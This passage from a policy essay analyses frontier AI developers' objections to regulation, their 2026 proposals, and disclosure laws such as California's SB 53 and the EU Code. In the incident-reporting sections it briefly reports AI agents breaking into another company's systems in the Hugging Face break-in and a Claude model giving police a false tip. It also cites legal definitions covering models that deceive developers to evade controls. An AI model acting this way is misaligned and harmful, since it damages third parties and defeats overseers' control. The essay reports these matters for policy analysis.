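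Anthropic also called AI safety a "nascent field" in which researchers were still working out best practices, so the state might require measures that did not work. California could not have learned from Anthropic's files or staff which measures would prevent a catastrophe that had never happened, because the company did not know either. Anthropic offered good evidence of this shared ignorance. Its leaders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments to add safeguards as models become more capable, but staff found many ambiguities when they first applied the policy to a product launch.

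That episode weakens the complaint about inexperienced agencies. The people who drafted the policy had as much firsthand experience of frontier models as anyone, yet they wrote an unclear one. They discovered its faults by using it, and a state agency could have gained the same kind of practice by applying a rule. The faults were also easy to describe. When Anthropic announced a revised policy in October 2024, it listed some of the ways it had fallen short of the old one, including finishing a set of tests three days late and uncertainty about where to record changes to tests. Legislators could have learned from such a list without having trained a model.

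The bill also required developers to describe their tests precisely enough for others to repeat them. Anthropic wanted a looser standard, because a training run can last several months and nobody can list every test in advance. It compared safety policies to "wet clay" and warned against locking the industry into poor practices. Regulators could not solve this problem by obtaining documents or recruiting staff, since some of the tests do not exist when the run begins. A rule could let developers file a plan at the start and revise it during the run.

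The bill set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and Anthropic asked for 15 days. It wrote that, in its experience of deploying models, the shorter deadline was more likely to distract the people handling an incident than to help, but it gave no example or figure. This objection rests on withheld information rather than know-how, because Anthropic could have written down how many incidents it had handled, how long each took to understand, and how many hours a first notice would have taken to write. Legislators could have used those records to judge the claim themselves, although the right deadline also depends on how fast the authorities could act. Since then, California has passed a 2025 law allowing 15 days for most incidents, and New York has passed one allowing 72 hours.

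Some of the letter's other objections had little to do with knowledge. Anthropic feared that an agency with a broad, vague mandate might follow its own opinions or political agenda. It considered the bill's uniform pricing rule irrelevant to safety, and its checks on cloud customers a duplicate of federal requirements. Another amendment Anthropic proposed would have reduced what the state knew. The bill would have required developers to file their plans and various other documents with the division, but Anthropic wanted them to publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years.

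Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, after the committee had adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and removed the division. It still preferred rewarding good results to prescribing methods, because developers were "better positioned than most other actors" to discover which practices work. Developers have that advantage partly because of their know-how and partly because they hold the models, which outsiders could test if given access. Anthropic also acknowledged that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans or what their tests had found, and gave this as a reason to require disclosure. It thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

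### OpenAI and the federal agencies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on the same August day to oppose the bill (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon credited federal bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its new AI Safety Institute, with "in-depth policy and technical expertise". He argued that they, rather than California, should deal with the risk that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. His position was close to the opposite of Schmidt's claim a year earlier that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible.

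Neither OpenAI's documents nor its engineers would have closed this gap for California, because much of the sensitive knowledge about weapons is in government files. The objection was about which government should act. Kwon added that if states recruited experts, they would reduce the limited expertise of federal agencies. The supply of experts was certainly small, but developers, including OpenAI, were competing for the same people with far more money than any state.

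OpenAI has since repeated the argument. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wrote that national and European bodies could carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do". By July 2026 OpenAI supported state laws requiring disclosure in California, New York and Illinois, and audits as well in Illinois, so its objection had narrowed to states testing the models themselves. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued that such testing needs expertise, resources and access that no state can fully replicate. Only the federal government can grant access to classified systems. But Lehane also cited federal experts' ability to work closely with OpenAI's teams, and OpenAI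 could choose to work that closely with a state at any time.

### The proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared the plans and found that all three leaders wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. So none of them still argued that outsiders were unable to judge a frontier model.

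In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had not asked for binding rules earlier. He cited the "Hayekian point" that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or might act destructively by itself, but that it was less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for and reduce them.

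Hayek's argument fits this situation poorly because it concerns facts that people on the spot know and a central planner does not, while Amodei described something that the people on the spot did not know either. Giving regulators Anthropic's files or staff in 2023 would have left them as uncertain as Anthropic.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the threat to cybersecurity that Anthropic had discovered in its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. He proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an aircraft. Anthropic had predicted 22 months earlier that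 prescriptive rules might suit the industry in two to three years. It dropped its objection at about that time, which is some evidence that its stated reason was sincere. But in this case a developer decided when people knew enough to regulate, largely on evidence from its own model.

In its June agenda, OpenAI (2026) also asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most capable models, and asked it to override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI wrote in *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* that policymakers should not have to make decisions "in the dark".

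This plan treats government testers as skilled enough to evaluate a model but gives them little power over it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for such a law that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. OpenAI had cited the shortage of expertise as a reason to keep states out, but under its own plan, a shortage at CAISI would benefit developers.

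Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) goes furthest in treating expertise as something a regulator can buy. Google argued that frontier AI moves too fast for "traditional bureaucracy" and proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. It modeled the FARO on bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FARO could pay market salaries to attract AI experts, and its staff could hold security clearances. If salaries can solve the problem, the objection to an ordinary agency is largely about pay, and a legislature could address it by letting the agency pay more instead of handing the work to an industry-funded body.

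Google also suggested that the FARO could reduce "information asymmetries" across the industry, but the audit rules it proposed would preserve some of them. Independent auditors would see only a set list of documents, such as model cards, which are developers' summaries of their models. Google wanted this limit to keep auditors from losing or disclosing sensitive intellectual property. A company could also respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. The FARO might then have excellent engineers but little information that was not already public. In the worked example of the safeguard whose cost only the developer knows, skilled staff did not help a regulator that lacked the cost figures. Google did envisage deeper audits once standards exist.

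Google objected that the amount of compute used in training is a poor measure of a model's risk, because a compute threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. It accepted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a placeholder until someone develops a standard based on what models can do. Nobody, including Google, has such a standard yet, so a regulator could not resolve this objection by hiring staff or obtaining company files.

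In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the idea that "a small set of experts" who control superintelligence should decide what is best for humanity, in *The Future is for Everyone*. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* quotes his proposal that companies share partly trained versions of new models for government review before training finishes. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the positions of five companies, reports that Meta also offered technical staff. Meta opposed reviews before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month.

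Disclosure and hiring would not remove that ground, since it concerns competition. The offer would give a regulator information and engineers, though on Meta's terms. The engineers would still be Meta employees, and a partly trained model may be unrepresentative of the finished one, as the temporary 28-point drop in the K2 Team's scores shows. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits in Meta's proposals. In September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Zuckerberg thinks market forces would push companies to make their models safe. A government that accepted the whole package could learn a great deal about Meta's next model but have no say over its release.

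### Sorting the grounds

The table lists 15 grounds from these documents and the result of applying the two questions to each. "Neither" means the ground concerns something other than a developer's know-how, withheld information or shared ignorance.

| Developer and date | Objection | Stated ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2024 | State agencies should not set safety standards | They have no firsthand experience | Know-how |
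| Anthropic, July 2024 | The state should not prescribe safety plans | Best practices are still unsettled | Shared ignorance |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | The same | Its own policy proved ambiguous in use | Shared ignorance |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Developers should not have to fix every test in advance | Training runs last months and methods change | Shared ignorance |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | 72 hours is too short for incident reports | Its experience of deployment | Withheld information |
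| Anthropic, July 2024 | Agencies would have too much discretion | They might follow a political agenda | Neither |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Pricing and customer-check rules should go | They are irrelevant or duplicate federal rules | Neither |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Reward results, do not prescribe methods | Developers are best placed to find what works | Know-how, in part |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2026 | States should not test for national security risks | Federal agencies have the expertise and access | Neither: the knowledge is mostly the government's |
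| OpenAI, 2024 to 2026 | States should not each write their own rules | A patchwork slows innovation | Neither |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Binding rules were premature in 2023 and 2024 | The form of the risks was unclear | Shared ignorance |
| Google, June 2026 | An ordinary agency should not regulate | It is too slow, and a new body could pay for experts | Know-how, which salaries can buy |
| Google, June 2026 | Auditors should see only set documents | Intellectual property might leak | Withheld information |
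| Google, June 2026 | Compute should not define frontier models for long | It measures risk badly, and no better standard exists | Shared ignorance |
| Meta, August 2026 | Reviews should not delay releases | A month could cost the US its lead | Neither |

Three of the 15 grounds depend on know-how, two on withheld information, five on shared ignorance and five on none of these. Know-how therefore accounts for three of the ten that concern knowledge. These proportions are rough, because the grounds could be divided differently. If Anthropic's ambiguities count as an illustration of the unsettled field, shared ignorance drops to four of 14. If OpenAI's point about federal expertise counts as know-how, know-how rises to four of 15. Counting the several smaller requests in Anthropic's July letter, most of them about cost or legal drafting, would add to the group that depends on none of the three.

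The sample is also small and uneven. Nine of the grounds come from Anthropic, which explained itself at greater length than the others, and one comes from Meta. The sample leaves out Microsoft, which proposed a licensing agency for AI in 2023, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. It also includes only grounds that companies chose to publish. Their lobbyists may tell officials something different in private, and a company's stated ground may not be its main reason.

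This method probably undercounts the withheld-information group most, because no company would object to a rule by saying that it has withheld the relevant facts. A company is more likely to appeal to experience, as Anthropic did over the 72-hour deadline. A reader can recognise withheld information in such a claim only by asking what records the experience has left.

### The case against early rules

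The developers' best argument is that early rules may turn out to be mistaken. If a legislature had listed the required safety tests for frontier models in 2024, it would have had to guess which dangers mattered. Developers would have run those tests on every model and hired people to document them, and auditors would have learned to check them. If a test turned out to be useless, developers would have had to keep running it until the legislature changed the law, and the staff doing so would have had less time to look for new dangers.

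Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen this happen several times with its own voluntary policies. He thought it very likely that, with a fixed list, minor requirements would take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy.

Other evidence supports him. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper to run within a year, so a law requiring the first version would soon have been wasteful. Agencies can also be slow to fill in details that a legislature leaves to them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law Congress passed in 2022.

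The 95 percent figure is an illustration, since Amodei gave no breakdown of Anthropic's compliance work. Anthropic could publish one to show legislators which kinds of requirement wasted the most effort. A company that is free to rewrite its voluntary policy may also drop a requirement because it is inconvenient rather than useless, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the records.

More important, the argument counts against fixed lists, but outside rules can take other forms. Anthropic accepted this in its August 2024 letter, which recommended "very adaptable regulation", with examples including outside auditors and a duty to have a safety process whose contents the law does not prescribe. Shared ignorance is a good reason to make a rule easy to revise, but it does not show that the developer should revise it, because the developer does not have the missing knowledge either.

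The 2024 letters did not mention that waiting also delays regulators' learning. Regulators learn by regulating, just as Anthropic's staff learned by applying their own policy. If California had set up the Frontier Model Division in 2025 with power only to read safety plans and ask questions, its staff would have had a year or more of practice by the time Amodei called for a regulator that could block releases. Deleting the division protected developers from its early mistakes but also kept the state from gaining the experience that Anthropic had criticised it for lacking.

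### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Critics of the developers' proposals have alleged capture in two nearly opposite forms: that the largest companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply, and that the industry uses its influence to keep rules weak.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that the plan included a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology,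 called the plan obvious regulatory capture. He wrote that large companies could absorb the costs because they were fixed, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

A hypothetical $10 million audit shows how fixed costs have this effect. It would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Sacks is right that a rule applying equally to both would protect the larger company, whatever its motives in asking for the rule. The concern matters most to companies that sell to businesses and do not compete to build the most capable model. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a Canadian developer of this kind, among the competitors that pushed back against the leading companies' calls for regulation.

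Developers mainly reply that their proposals exempt small companies. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A $10 million audit would then cost a covered company at most about 2 percent of its AI revenue or 1 percent of its research spending. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also wanted the duties to fall on a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not on start-ups. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates object that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially those that users can download and modify. Developers can therefore use a threshold to meet Sacks's objection only by exempting these models.

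Even with the threshold, a pause that applied equally to all frontier developers could help the leading company stay ahead. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want others to bear burdens that it has already accepted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture, and he committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators before any law required it. Accepting the burden first is some evidence of sincerity, but it would also make sense for a company that expected the law to follow and wanted its rivals to face the same burden.

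For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the other form of capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Asked how companies exert this influence, 15 mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, and nine managing the information that reaches policymakers. The last method uses withheld information as leverage. The study records the opinions of a small group, gathered before the leading developers had asked for binding federal tests, and it does not show how much effect any of these methods had.

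Events in 2026 fit the experts' worry better than Sacks's charge. In early September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would run the regulator under both models Washington was considering, and that Zuckerberg had reportedly called President Trump about the proposal. On 29 September the leading developers signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. VandeHei and Allen noted in December that Congress had passed no new law in the 11 weeks since Amodei's September essay. If the largest companies were seeking strict rules to shut out their rivals, they had not obtained them. This does not prove capture, since the Trump administration had its own objections to regulation.

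Lehane responded to the worry about concentrated power by arguing that frontier developers already set most of their own rules, so publicly accountable standards would reduce their power. That would depend on who wrote and checked the standards. The companies that the FARO regulated would fund it and have representatives on its board, and many of its experts would probably be their former employees. As a safeguard, Google proposes that a federal agency could veto the FARO's rules. To use the veto well, the agency would need people able to recognise a bad rule, and it would have to compete for them with the FARO, which would pay more.

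## What disclosure laws require and what they leave out

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, mainly about disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. These laws make developers disclose some of what they used to withhold, but they cover safety plans and serious incidents much more fully than compute, training data or the cost of safeguards.

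SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), a law firm's blog, the framework must cover how they secure the parameters of unreleased models, respond to incidents, and manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a shorter report with each new model they release.

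*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them devise their own safety practices but requires them to publish evidence that officials can check. The evidence should also help legislators avoid acting too early or too late. By the time the report came out, one author had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential reports, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

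New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is close to California's, largely because the legislature rewrote it after the governor signed it. Illinois copied most of the same duties. The state also added independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, which advocates had failed to get into the two earlier laws. The audits start in 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

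In Europe, the AI Act sets developers' duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how to meet them. A developer that does not sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies. The table compares the European duties with those of the three states.

| Information | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No figure required; New York makes large developers register | Notice to the Commission when a model reaches 10²⁵ operations; the figure on request |
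| Training data | Nothing in the three safety laws; a separate California law requires a public summary | Public summary, mostly in broad ranges; more on request |
| Incidents | Confidential report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if someone may die | Confidential report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Safeguard costs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every quarter in California and New York | Safety framework; a detailed report once the model is on the market |
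| Largest fine | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for a repeat violation in New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws differ more in their fines than in what they require. California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, about 15 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which was nearly $10 billion. If the state caught one violation in twenty, that fine would deter only a developer that gained less than $50,000 by breaking the rule. A lawsuit or bad publicity may deter a company more. The European limit would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

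### Figures that stay in the files

A developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 in effect admits that it has passed 10²⁶ operations. The public cannot tell whether it has used slightly more than that or ten times as many, but European officials can find out. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Code's documentation form covers the compute, time and energy used in training. Developers keep the completed form and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

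The United States began to build a federal compute register and then abandoned it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model, and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department dropped the proposed rule. Since then no American law has required a developer to disclose its compute to anyone.

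The relevant American law on training data is California's AB 2013, one of 18 AI laws that Cooley (2026), a law firm, counted from the state's 2023 and 2024 sessions. It applies regardless of how much compute was used to train a model. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI for the public to post a summary that covers where their datasets came from, roughly how large they are, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

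The European summary follows a fixed template that gives outsiders information they could not get before. A developer must list the web domains that supplied the most text, up to a tenth of all the domains it collected from. This helps a publisher find out whether a company took its articles, but it is much less useful to a safety regulator. The template groups the amount of text into three ranges, the highest being anything above 10 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, a small model trained on 11 trillion, would fall into the same range as one trained on ten times as much, so nobody could work out a model's compute from the summary. Developers must state whether they licensed any data from rights holders, but not from whom. Neither the template nor AB 2013 requires a developer to measure how much of its training data overlaps with test questions.

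### Incidents too small to report

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, a gap that Wiener called a mistake. Most people would expect an incident-reporting law to cover that kind of event.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that broke into another company's systems,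 injured nobody and did limited damage do not fit easily into any of these categories. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have counted either.

A developer can therefore still keep its near misses private. The definition does spare the state notices about routine faults, but rule-writers learn most from failures that a safeguard stopped or that happened to do no damage, because these are far more common than disasters. If a law requires reports only of disasters, most reports will arrive too late to help prevent one.

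The European Code is broader in that its duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases it, as Kwon and Casper note. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A break-in by a developer's own agents could fall under the five-day limit even if it injured no one.

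The public will mostly not see the reports that the state receives. The California Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries that combine the figures and omit the companies' names, but the reports are exempt from public-records law, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the office may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require any reports to be sent to California. If Congress passed a strong law that sent reports only to Washington, the state could stop learning about incidents even if every developer followed the rules.

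### Safeguard costs and internal use

No law in the table makes a developer report what its safety measures cost. A framework must describe the measures, so a developer that screens requests with a classifier would have to describe the classifier, but not how much extra computing power it needs. The European Code comes closest by asking signatories to give the staff responsible for severe risks enough people, money and computing power, but each company decides what is enough. Disclosure laws therefore don't cover the information that gives a developer the most leverage over a proposed rule. A legislature considering a new safeguard in 2027 will know that several developers already use something like it, but will still have to ask them what it would cost the rest.

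Large developers must send California and New York a quarterly summary of how they have assessed the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but officials have no right to the test results behind it. Both states also require a developer to review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines that word, which could refer to how long the company has used the model, how many employees use it, or how far other systems depend on it. The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. If it assesses a model in January, then adjusts it daily through February and connects it to several internal tools, the state receives nothing more until the next quarterly summary, provided no single change is large by the company's own criteria.

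In Europe, the detailed report on a model's abilities is due when the developer places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly see the general safety framework. Kwon and Casper offer an untested reading of the Act under which such a model could still count as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a working system for its own use, because the preamble treats this as equivalent to a release.

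Charnock and colleagues argue that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts a developer should disclose about internal models. Their own list includes the share of the company's running compute that goes to internal models, how long the models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest publishing test scores for internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the company upgrades one. A regulator could compare such figures from one quarter to the next and ask why one had doubled, which would be hard to do with a written statement that the risk remains acceptable.

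### Finding out who is covered

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company, demands the company's records, and then checks whether it has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for models that a company uses only internally. Whether the law applies depends on the model's compute, its abilities and how the company uses it, and the regulator cannot legally demand those facts until it knows that the law applies.

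The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, which is much more than any state can get. But the department would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant models would take effect only when a model leaves the company. A developer could use a very capable model internally for years, in breach of the bill, without anyone outside finding out. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, which partly solves this problem. The register identifies the developers but not the models they run internally.

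The circle is easier to break than it sounds. Tax authorities don't know in advance who has earned an income either, so they make people declare it, punish those who don't, and check the declarations against reports from employers and banks. Cloud companies and chip makers could provide a similar check, since they know who has bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. The 2023 American order moved in this direction by requiring companies to report large computing clusters. Current laws require declarations but no second source to check them against. For now this matters less than it might, because the few companies able to train such models are mostly well known, and listed companies also publish their revenue.

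The problem is more serious for a company with a lot of investors' money and no product. After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the company said it would not release a product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Under SB 53, a company like this could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a framework or send quarterly summaries, because it would not have $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal addresses this by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

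Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would extend disclosure about internal use nationwide. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist and Khan, August 2026) describes both. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require public frameworks, confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal use, and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require developers to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. That duty depends on a model's capabilities rather than its compute, so it avoids some problems with compute thresholds, but only the developer is in a position to notice the capability. Neither bill had become law by early December.

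### The first year in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the evidence about how it works covers less than a year and comes almost entirely from one state. Developers did publish frameworks. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced Anthropic's two weeks before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years. On this account, Anthropic disclosed little that was new because of the law, though the law made its commitments harder to abandon quietly.

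Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which may go beyond the framework the law requires or differ from it. This is sensible if the company wants to try stricter commitments without risking a fine for each failure, but it means the state can enforce only what Anthropic chose to put in the required framework.

Disputes have arisen over what a company's own words commit it to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. Fortune reported OpenAI's reply that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's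 second allegation, made in September, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its newest models.

Neither allegation is a finding. An outside group could make both only because OpenAI had published its commitments, so the law gave outsiders some means of checking. The February dispute also shows a drawback of penalizing companies for breaking their own promises. They have a reason to word those promises loosely, and the company that makes the most specific ones is the easiest to accuse.

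ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That was the case in the first summer, when the state learned of the Hugging Face break-in at the same time as everyone else. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A subpoena can obtain the underlying records that the quarterly summaries leave out, so California's strongest tool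 for getting withheld information existed long before SB 53. Bonta could use it because the victim was another company and the attack had become public.

Employees are the other possible source, but the law protects fewer of them than its publicity suggests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had limited who qualifies. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on the training team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

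Nobody outside the state government yet knows how many incident reports California has received. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide, notes that the state must publish yearly figures starting on 1 January 2027. Even then, the figures will not show which developer reported what, so readers will not be able to tell whether a company files many reports because it is thorough or because its carelessness causes many incidents.

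In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years before (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting proposals appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set the minimum standards. That would address the problem of loosely worded promises, but California would no longer rely on the developers' expertise to decide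 what the promises should be. Most of the recommendations would need legislation.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Developers' main legal objection is that disclosure destroys their property. xAI made this argument when it sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It claimed that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, that publishing even a summary would amount to the state taking its property without paying, and that the law forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law during the case. He found that xAI had described its secrets in general terms and had not identified one that the required summary would reveal. The ruling is preliminary, but it held xAI to the rule that a developer must describe a secret to protect it.

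American courts have given some weight to trade-secret objections to disclosure. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that pesticide makers had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Constitution, and that the government could owe compensation if it broke a promise to keep them confidential. A company that submitted data knowing that the agency might publish it had no such claim, because it had accepted this as a condition of selling its product. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette.

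Together, the cases favour laws that announce in advance what officials will publish, and they favour confidential reports over publication. SB 53 follows both principles. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A&O Shearman notes that they must describe and justify their redactions as far as the reasons for them allow. They must also keep the full version for five years. A reader of a heavily redacted framework therefore still learns what kind of information is missing and why.

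The argument that disclosure laws compel speech may be harder to answer. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court reasoned that the state was forcing companies to take positions on contested questions, not just to state facts about their products. A developer could make the same argument against having to describe catastrophic risks it thinks unlikely. The state could reply that SB 53 lets the company describe its own practices in its own words. A law requiring developers to disclose the compute used in a training run would be easier to defend, because the number of operations is a fact, not an opinion. So far, legislators have mostly required developers to describe their views of risk and have left out such figures, even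 though the constitutional argument against requiring figures is weaker.

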